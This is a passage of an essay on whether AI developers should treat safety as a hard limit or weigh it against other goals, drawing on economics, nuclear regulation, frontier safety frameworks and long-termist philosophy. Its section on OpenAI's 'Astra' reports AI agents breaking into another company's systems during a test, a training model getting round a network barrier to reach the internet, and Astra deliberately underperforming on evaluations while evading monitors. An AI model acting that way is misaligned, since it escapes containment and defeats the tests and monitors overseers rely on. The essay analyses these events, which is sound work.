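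Rawls saw that a lexical order of principles works only if the first makes a definite demand that a society can meet. Otherwise, the later principles never come into play. He thought the principle of utility, which tells people to maximise total happiness, could not come first because something could always add a little more happiness. Equal basic liberty can come first because a society can finish giving everyone the vote and freedom of conscience, and then argue about incomes. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reprints the resulting rule, which lets a society restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty. Rawls doubted that a lexical order could ever be strictly correct, but offered his own as a good approximation in favourable conditions.

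Like maximising happiness, minimising the risk of catastrophe is a task with no end, because engineers can always run another test or wait another month. If a developer must make the risk as low as possible, its other goals matter only when it chooses between equally safe options. If it must keep the risk below one in a thousand, it can meet that limit and then pursue other goals. Anyone who wants safety to come first but also wants medicine to count for something should therefore prefer a limit.

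The economist Herbert Simon thought that organisations mostly work with limits. His example in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The choice of foods depends on both cost and nutrients, so Simon thought it more accurate to call the whole set of requirements the goal, although people usually call low cost the goal and the nutrients constraints. On this view, the goal of a developer that has to be profitable, lawful and safe is to meet all three requirements, and no single one is its "real" goal.

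Simon also noticed that people use some requirements to think up options and others only to check them. This matters because people tend to stop looking once they find an option that passes. An engineer who wants a bigger model and then tests it for danger will end up with a different model from one who starts by asking what would make a model controllable, even if both must meet the same requirements. Because a limit is only a check, it can stop a dangerous training run but won't prompt anybody to invent interpretability. A developer with a limit therefore still needs people whose job is to look for safer options.

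### Roy's safety-first rule

Finance has had a precise "safety first" rule since 1952, when the British economist A. D. Roy published *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*. Roy thought people seeking practical advice would not welcome being told to maximise expected utility. He assumed instead that investors mostly want to avoid disaster.

The investor first names a disastrous return, d, such as a loss that would bankrupt him. If an investment has an expected return m, which is higher than d, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the return varies, then

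probability of a return of d or less ≤ σ²/(m − d)².

This holds for any distribution of returns. Roy's investor minimizes the right-hand side by choosing the investment with the highest (m − d)/σ. Suppose he counts a loss of 10 per cent as a disaster and can buy one of three hypothetical funds with normally distributed returns.

| Fund | Expected return | Standard deviation | (m − d)/σ | Chance of disaster |
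|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 5% | 5% | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| Mixed | 7% | 7% | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| Shares | 12% | 20% | 1.1 | 14% |

Roy's rule picks the bonds because it minimizes the chance of disaster, even though the investor gives up two points of return to reduce a chance that was already below one per cent. In 1955 the American economist Lester Telser turned the rule into a limit on that chance. Under his version, the investor picks the highest expected return among the investments whose chance of disaster is below a chosen figure. If that figure is one per cent, the investor buys the mixed fund.

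Applying Telser's rule requires two numbers, one for how bad a disaster is and one for the highest acceptable probability of one. AI developers have mostly published only the number for how bad a disaster is.

### "Overriding priority" in nuclear power

In *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency define a good nuclear safety culture as one that gives "overriding priority" to ensuring that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, a trivial safety issue warrants little attention.

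The same group had already set numerical targets in 1988. Severe core damage should occur less than about once in 10,000 years of operation at an existing plant, and about ten times less often at a new one. If safety literally came before everything else, the operators would shut the reactors down and these targets would be pointless.

Regulators also weigh safety against cost. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides risk into three bands. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

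The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires whatever is necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. Beyond that, it generally orders changes to an existing plant only if they would add substantially to safety and the improvement justifies the expense. For that comparison, in 1995 it valued avoided radiation at $2,000 per person-rem, a unit of the total dose to a population. In nuclear power, safety therefore overrides other goals only until protection is adequate.

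AI developers can't simply copy this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) points out that nuclear risk assessment deals with a narrow set of accidents, those that could damage the core and release radioactivity. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and there are no past disasters from which to estimate frequencies. He expects mature methods could take decades, and he would rather have developers publish rough commitments now and revise them often than wait. That seems right for a first draft, but it means developers currently decide what to release using limits that nobody has justified in detail.

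### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks are rough commitments that generally take this form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay the model if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published fairly detailed versions by the end of 2024. Anthropic has since rewritten its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

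OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such limits work. OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track, currently three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI. Each could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. These harms are much smaller than the existential catastrophes that Maxipok is about.

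For each of these areas, OpenAI describes two levels of capability and ties requirements to them. Its description of the cybersecurity levels refers to zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws that its makers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
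| Critical | Produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

OpenAI then tests the model, starting with automated tests. It chooses in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a level. If the results are unclear, experts may test the model by hand, or outside organisations may run longer trials. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might find a way round the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as the least the model can do, since somebody may later get more out of it with better tools. Karnofsky would also like developers to design one very hard test for each danger, such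 as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has reached the level. It also reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until its safeguards are adequate, and a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards even during development.

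All of this puts the limit on what a model can do, not on P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe. That is sensible because engineers can test whether a model breaks into a browser, but they can't test P. The probability matters again when someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rightly complains that the phrase is almost meaningless, because anyone would want to sufficiently minimise the risk at any level of danger. OpenAI does list possible safeguards in an appendix, but as illustrations rather than a checklist.

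In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. OpenAI set the capability levels in advance but left people to judge how much risk was acceptable after the model was finished.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026. The month before, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release.

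In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, one of the upcoming models, had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

Eleven days later, many of these projects and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, so for a few weeks it ranked its research programmes by their connection with safety. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

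On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

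When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access for more defenders to follow. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic monitors also read the model's reasoning and can stop it mid-task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

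OpenAI never halted all development of Astra, although its rule for the Critical level was to "halt further development". It has two defences. On 7 August it had found only that Astra might be at the Critical level. And the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards, which it had arguably done by the time it found that Astra was at that level. On this reading, the rule may never have required OpenAI to stop. A limit is rather weak if a developer can meet it by writing its own standard. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document in the middle of August.

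Still, OpenAI delayed its most important model and held back its largest training run because of the limit. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A developer that treated safety as one consideration among many might not have accepted these delays and expenses with competitors close behind.

Astra's safety is harder to judge. OpenAI set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately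 do badly on an evaluation without getting caught. This ability threatens a framework's tests, which are meant to reveal what a model can do, as well as its monitors, which are meant to catch what the model does.

Since then, OpenAI has responded to a Critical rating more by restricting release than by halting work. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that finds and exploits software flaws and is also rated Critical. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that only vetted security customers can use it. OpenAI did stop work again in September, but for a different reason. On 20 September a research model in training got round a network barrier and reached the internet, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

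### The price inside a limit

The main objection to limits is that they hide how much value a developer gives up for safety. In the example of the three programmes, a developer that required P to be at least 0.90 rejected C, the larger model, with an expected value of 97.9, and chose B, medical AI, with an expected value of 91.8. The developer gave up 6.1 units of expected value to avoid one percentage point of risk. Those expected values already include the loss of the future in a catastrophe, so the 6.1 units are an additional sacrifice for safety.

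Refusing C could make sense if a catastrophe is worth less than zero. Let its value be −D. Then B is worth 91.8 − 0.10D and C is worth 97.9 − 0.11D, so B is better only if D is more than 610. A developer that refuses C therefore acts as if a catastrophe were at least about six times as bad as a good future is good.

But the same developer also chose B over A (interpretability), although A was half a point safer. A is worth 90.5 − 0.095D, so choosing B makes sense only if D is less than 260. No value of D fits both decisions. The developer is either giving up too much to stay within the limit or giving up too little for extra safety once within it.

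It is also unclear who chose the rate and why. Karnofsky notes that developers published their first capability thresholds without explaining how they chose them. For his own list, he looked for capabilities that, without protections, carry a "nontrivial" chance of more than $100 billion of damage or a "substantial" chance of more than $10 billion. Outsiders can at least dispute those sums, though he still uses the two adjectives in place of probabilities. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is of a similar size, but it doesn't show how much medical progress OpenAI would give up to avoid one percentage point of risk.

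The objection is right that every limit implies an exchange rate between safety and other goals. But that doesn't mean developers should drop the limit and calculate with the rate directly, because the people doing the calculation usually want a particular answer. Suppose a developer weighs its goals with D set at 800, as in the earlier comparison where B scored 11.8 and C scored 9.9. If the team behind C persuades the managers that its model would make a good future worth 113 instead of 110, C's score rises to 12.6 and C is chosen. Nobody could check such a small change in such a vague quantity. Under a limit, the team's claims about how good its model will be make no difference. The team can still argue that the model is safer than it looks, but an outside reviewer then has only one claim to examine.

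There is also a moral reason not to let a developer exceed the limit whenever the benefits are large enough. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no say in the developer's decision, and many would get little of the benefit. Britain's upper bound on the risk to a nuclear plant's neighbours similarly applies however much everyone else gains from the electricity. If the limit is on how much danger a company may impose on other people, a developer can consistently refuse C and prefer B to A, because it isn't entitled to pursue C and B is the better of the two permitted projects.

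This reply works only if the limit deserves that authority. At a minimum, someone with no stake in the model's success should set the limit before the developer has a model it is tempted to exempt, and should give reasons for it. OpenAI set its capability levels in advance, but it gave few reasons for where it put them, and its own leadership decides whether a model has met the standard.

### Risk just under the limit

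A developer that treats safety as a limit gets no credit for being much safer than the limit requires. If it is under pressure to raise revenue or move faster, it will tend to take as much risk as the limit allows.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. If a developer's estimate of P can be off by two points, a project estimated at 0.905 may pass even though its true P is 0.885. The projects that pass will also include a disproportionate number whose danger the testers underestimated, because those whose danger they overestimated tend to fail. A developer that wants a true P of at least 0.90 can allow for these errors by requiring an estimate of 0.92. OpenAI does something similar when it treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

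Britain's middle band of risk is a better remedy for the lack of credit for extra safety. The developer in the example would have to ask whether it could get some of A's extra safety at a reasonable cost, even though B is already within the limit. The regulator has to say what cost is grossly disproportionate, so it must again decide how much extra safety is worth, but only for projects that are already tolerable.

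Risks also add up over time. If a developer applies its limit to each model separately, and each model carries an independent one per cent chance of catastrophe, ten models carry a combined chance of 9.6 per cent. A limit on the whole programme of releases would cap the total, but the developer would then have to decide how much of the permitted risk to allot to each model.

### Many developers, each within its own limit

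The same arithmetic applies across companies. If six developers each keep their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe to one per cent, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9 per cent in a year and about 45 per cent over ten years, even though every developer has kept to its limit. To hold the total to one per cent a year, each developer would have to keep its own risk to about 0.17 per cent.

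Nuclear power has this problem too. The world has roughly 400 reactors, so if each exactly met the 1988 target for existing plants, severe core damage would occur somewhere about every 25 years. Society may be able to tolerate that because most such accidents would stay local, but it could not accept the same reasoning about human extinction.

AI developers don't share a single safety limit. Axios reported that in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down Astra, Anthropic announced that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but neither was responsible for the combined risk.

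The risks from different developers' models also overlap. If attackers can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. OpenAI allows for this by letting itself relax its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are reasonable for one company, but if every developer adopted them, the least careful one could lower the standard for all the others.

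## A good future as the goal, rather than a safe one

A limit on risk rules out some projects, but a developer still has to decide what to aim for within that limit. Some philosophers think a good future should be the one goal that governs this choice. Humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a poor future. These philosophers disagree about what makes a future good: the value of civilisation over billions of years, human flourishing, or longer and richer lives for people who are alive today.

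### Two ways to improve the future

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Beyond Existential Risk*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They write for people who already think that the most important thing about today's biggest decisions is their effect on the very long term. Many of those people follow Bostrom's rule, Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi think the rule leads them to miss good opportunities and sometimes do harm.

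They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money. With P and K as before, and a catastrophe worth zero, the gain from x is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The term after it is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the surviving world better. The three programmes from the earlier example divide up as follows.

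| Programme | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, interpretability | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B, medical AI | 0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| C, larger model | −1.0 | +8.9 | +7.9 |

A developer who follows Maxipok looks only at existential impact. That would do little harm if existential impact were a reliable guide to the total. MacAskill and Assadi therefore restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact. This is false in the table, because C is best overall and worst on existential impact.

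But those numbers are invented, and they don't account for timescale. If K covers the whole future, a cure that arrives ten years early hardly changes it, and B's 1.8 shrinks to almost nothing. To show that Maxipok fails in practice, MacAskill and Assadi need to find actions that change K permanently.

### Are most futures either wonderful or worthless?

MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok's defenders assume that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some very large amount, whatever anyone does. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, nobody can raise K from 100 to 110, because the values of all surviving worlds already fall within a narrow range near the top. People can only make it more likely that the future is one of the good ones.

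One reason to believe this is that decent civilisations might keep improving until they are nearly perfect. On this view, a civilisation that achieves 1 per cent of the possible value will eventually achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that powerful people may learn what is good and not care, or may even avoid learning it in case it changes their minds.

A subtler version of this argument relies on wealth. Most selfish wants are easy to satisfy, so once people are immensely rich, even a weak wish to do good might direct nearly all their spending. But some selfish wants have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Sincere moral wishes can also be mistaken, and might lead a civilisation to devote its galaxies to building temples.

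A different defence of Dichotomy is that there is a fairly low limit to how good a future can be. In one imagined future, a hundred billion people are free, healthy and wonderfully happy, and live on a restored Earth or beyond it if they prefer. Hardly anyone would swap that future for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. If it is already close to the limit, most civilisations that survive might get close too.

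But badness doesn't seem to have a limit. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy world is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who believes in the ceiling could therefore end up favouring extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok's defenders want. The ceiling also oddly implies that what people should do today depends on how well life went in ancient societies or on distant planets.

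MacAskill and Assadi are more open to the idea that the best use of resources, which they call "valorium", is over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. If only happiness matters, valorium is whatever produces the most happiness per unit of energy. If the idea is right, a civilisation that made something else would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence for this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic.

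Even if valorium exists, they think the future could achieve only part of its possible value, because different groups may control different parts of it. If the groups that make valorium hold a third of the galaxies, the future has about a third of its possible value. Slightly raising that share would do enormous good, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

One reader pointed out in reply that if a vast number of groups divide the future between them, their differences average out, so all such futures are worth about the same and survival again matters most. The argument from division therefore works only if the groups are few and large.

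MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who is unsure whether futures are all-or-nothing should average over both possibilities, and that this average has plenty of futures in the middle. They admit that if the best futures would be far better in the all-or-nothing case, that case could dominate the average even if it is unlikely. They answer that anyone who reasons this way must give even more weight to still more extreme theories, without end. That is a fair reason to distrust the reasoning, but it doesn't show that Dichotomy is false. At most, they have shown that nobody has given a good enough reason to rely on it.

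### Decisions that nobody can undo

Maxipok could be right for the simpler reason that nothing short of a catastrophe has lasting effects. Empires fall and ideologies fade, so perhaps no one alive today can affect K in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. AI systems that killed everyone and built their own civilisation would satisfy that rule, so people who accepted it would have no special reason to work on preventing an AI takeover.

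MacAskill and Assadi also think some changes will last. They use "lock-in" to mean that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century. Advanced AI makes lock-in possible because people can copy software exactly. A government could have an AI system enforce a constitution, keep copies of the system in many places, and restore the original whenever a copy began to change.

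Space settlement could have a similar effect. The distances between stars may make a star system easy to defend, so the groups that settle first might keep their territory and values indefinitely. Shorter-lived events can also matter if they come at the right time. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and acquire advanced AI within those twenty.

Some readers doubt that even an AI system could keep its values fixed, because it would go on learning, and what it learned might change how it understood its instructions. Nobody can test this over a thousand years. But lock-in doesn't have to be certain for the argument to work, only likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

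A developer who took lock-in seriously would fund work that a ranking by safety alone would leave out. MacAskill and Assadi suggest deciding how to treat AI systems that may have rights, using AI to help people think through moral questions, and preventing any one company or country from dominating. They would also postpone decisions that are hard to reverse, for instance with treaties that expire unless governments renew them. They call an issue a "grand challenge" if the decisions around it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The values that developers give their first very capable models would probably qualify, even if every option were safe.

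Sometimes existential impact and trajectory impact conflict. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without such a government, the comparison is:

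- without the government, 0.99 × 100 = 99;
- with the government, 1.00 × 95 = 95.

The government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5. Someone who follows Maxipok has to support it, even though it makes the future worse by four points overall.

This result depends on the figures. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the options would be worth 90 and 95, and the government would be the better choice. They are equal when the risk is 5 per cent. The 5 per cent loss under the government is much harder to estimate than the risk, because it involves valuing freedom for the rest of history. But leaving it out has the same effect as estimating it at zero.

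### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some readers defended Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which is all Bostrom claimed it to be. They argued that one wrong answer doesn't refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people could actually follow. MacAskill and Assadi give reasons to think that better actions exist than the ones Maxipok selects, but they say much less about how to find them, or whether people who tried would do better than people who followed Maxipok.

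The same critic suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which perhaps most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures destroy more than nine tenths of the possible value. Those lock-ins would already count as existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would try to prevent them. This seems plausible for a permanent tyranny and makes the disagreement smaller, but it doesn't cover a locked-in government that makes the future 5 per cent worse.

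A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Stopping AI development might reduce it, but so might continuing in the hope of making AI safe before someone careless builds it. This is a fair objection to Maxipok, but it counts even more against a wider goal, because a developer pursuing that goal needs to know how its work affects both P and K.

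### Human flourishing

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024), a white paper from the Lyceum Project, starts from human nature instead of the far future. Ober and Tasioulas think that a political community exists to help each of its members flourish, and that people flourish by reasoning, communicating and living together. They think AI systems should be "intelligent tools" for this purpose.

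They accept that safety is vitally important but think it is too narrow to be the main aim of regulation. It covers threats to "life and limb" and tends to leave out privacy, discrimination, free speech and decent working conditions. Focusing on safety also distracts people from asking what AI is for. They also think people have no reason to build an AI system unless it achieves some significant human good, and can't judge how serious a risk is without knowing what good the system might bring.

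Ober and Tasioulas also make a political complaint, that when governments treat AI like a product that needs a safety standard, they imply that everyone agrees on the aims and experts only have to work out the means. But someone has to decide how much safety to give up for fairness or efficiency. Ober and Tasioulas think there are no experts on that question, and they want the public to decide it.

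A wider goal can also be stricter. Ober and Tasioulas oppose the industry's aim of building AI that matches the full range of human abilities. They also oppose systematically replacing human work, because work gives people achievement, friendship, self-esteem and an understanding of the world. If they are right, programme C might make the future worse even if it never caused a catastrophe. If it lowered K from 100 to 95 instead of raising it to 110, its expected value would be 84.6 and it would rank last.

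They are less convincing about existential risk, which they call "seriously over-hyped" compared with AI's effects on justice, democracy and work. One reason they give is that an AI system with the full range of human abilities would be unlikely to be so morally obtuse that it would kill everyone to make paper clips. But earlier in the paper they argue that human morality depends on human nature, and that a being without our nature could hardly be attuned to it. If so, we should expect such a system to be morally obtuse.

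Flourishing is also what Hardie called an inclusive end, one made up of several goods, so it doesn't tell a manager which of them to fund. Ober and Tasioulas would probably agree, because they distrust any single heading for AI regulation, and their list of such headings includes "the good" as well as "safety".

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Delay matters little over the very long term, but people alive now could die because of it. The strongest case for hurrying is therefore about them.

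Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue with rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that AI may bring both faster growth and human extinction. Markus Academy (2023) gives the simple version of his model in notes on a talk. A planner chooses how many years, T, to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer and adds some risk of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption, which is how much good people get from what they consume. If δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and c is consumption today, the planner maximises

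e^(−δT) × u(c × e^(gT)).

The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds 10 per cent a year to consumption and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Best number of years to use AI | Total risk of extinction |
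|---|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 40 | 33% |
| Half the one before | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the one before | 2.4 | 2.4% |

The planner in the top row accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everybody to make people 55 times richer if they survive. The planner in the bottom row stops after less than two and a half years, when people are about 27 per cent richer. The planners agree on the facts about AI and disagree only about how much good more money does for people who already have a lot of it.

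Under the same assumptions, a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone or makes everyone permanently richer is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 1 − u(now)/u(later).

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Ten times richer | Unlimited riches | Ten times richer and twice as long to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 28% | Any risk below 100% | 64% |
| Half the one before | 13% | 14% | 57% |
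| A quarter of the one before | 7.6% | 7.7% | 54% |

If each doubling is worth half the one before, no amount of money justifies a risk above about 14 per cent, because money can add only so much to a life. Doubling the length of that life raises the cut-off to 57 per cent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports that Jones also found that AI that reduces mortality greatly increases the risk worth taking. Programme B's medicine is therefore a much better argument for gambling with everyone's survival than economic growth is.

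Results of this kind are fragile. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses, and the corrected results showed that pausing was best in some cases.

### An operation on a dying patient

Bostrom focuses on how long people live. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He deliberately leaves out the future generations that his 2003 argument relied on.

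Suppose these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a risk x of killing everyone, raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. People who care less about years further off should also accept less risk. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the 97 per cent falls to 44.

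These cut-offs compare launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At that point, another year of waiting loses as many expected years of life as it saves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waiting times.

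| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long if it is very fast.

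Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause often ends exactly when one of these faster periods does. In many cases it would be better to reach the finished system sooner, to start the fast research. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of reaching the finished system quickly and then pausing.

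However, the simple model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people each year, since most people now alive will die decades from now. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the actual death rate implies launching when the risk falls to about 6 per cent, rather than the 19 per cent or so implied by Bostrom's rate. A world that starts at 20 per cent should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait should be a little shorter than that because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but people who care only about the living still have more reason to be patient than the table suggests.

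People also have conflicting interests in the timing of a launch. The old and the sick gain most from an early one, while a healthy child can wait for better odds. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would mostly favour launching earlier.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy. He warns that a badly run pause could drive research underground or into less careful countries, but he also thinks it could help if a leading developer used its lead to take extra precautions.

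In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of its approach called concern for existing people one "caucus" in a "moral parliament", whose interests are worth working out separately. Using the paper this way is sensible, but a developer would need a much stronger argument to base a decision for everyone on that concern alone.

### What would a wider goal rule out?

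Managers have to be able to use a governing goal to decide which projects to stop. They can rarely use "a good future" this way because almost any team can claim to serve it, as with the developers' own mission statements. A team can say its new product will make people richer, healthier or freer, and nobody can prove the team wrong before the managers have to decide.

Small errors in K also have large effects. If the estimate of K for programme C could be wrong by 10 in either direction, the programme's expected value lies between 89 and 106.8, so it could be the worst of the four options or easily the best. P is hard to estimate too, but developers can learn something about it from tests and near misses, whereas a future that turns out 10 per cent less good than it might have been has no near misses to learn from.

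The people who want a wider goal also disagree about the larger model. Bostrom calculates that it is often better to reach advanced AI quickly. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that changing the timing of its arrival could give humanity more time to deliberate, and Ober and Tasioulas doubt that anyone should be trying to match the full range of human abilities. A board that adopted "a good future" as its goal would have to settle this dispute before it could allocate any computing power.

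MacAskill and Assadi's version is the most useful because showing a benefit isn't enough to meet it. A team would have to name something that people might soon settle permanently and explain how its work would change the outcome. Most product teams couldn't do that, and medical AI teams usually couldn't either, because their work mostly makes cures arrive sooner. The test is therefore demanding enough to guide decisions, but a patient who needs one of those cures has good reason to reject it.

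Safety is also easier to agree on. One of MacAskill and Assadi's readers remarked that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever. Even Ober and Tasioulas concede that talk of safety may have helped bring China to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Their warning against mistaking a useful slogan for the values that regulation should serve is fair, but rivals who share only a fear of catastrophe can still make rules to prevent one.

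A developer could still use a wider goal to choose among the projects that a limit on catastrophic risk allows. Within that limit, an exaggerated claim about K can at worst waste computing power.

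## The case against any single ranking

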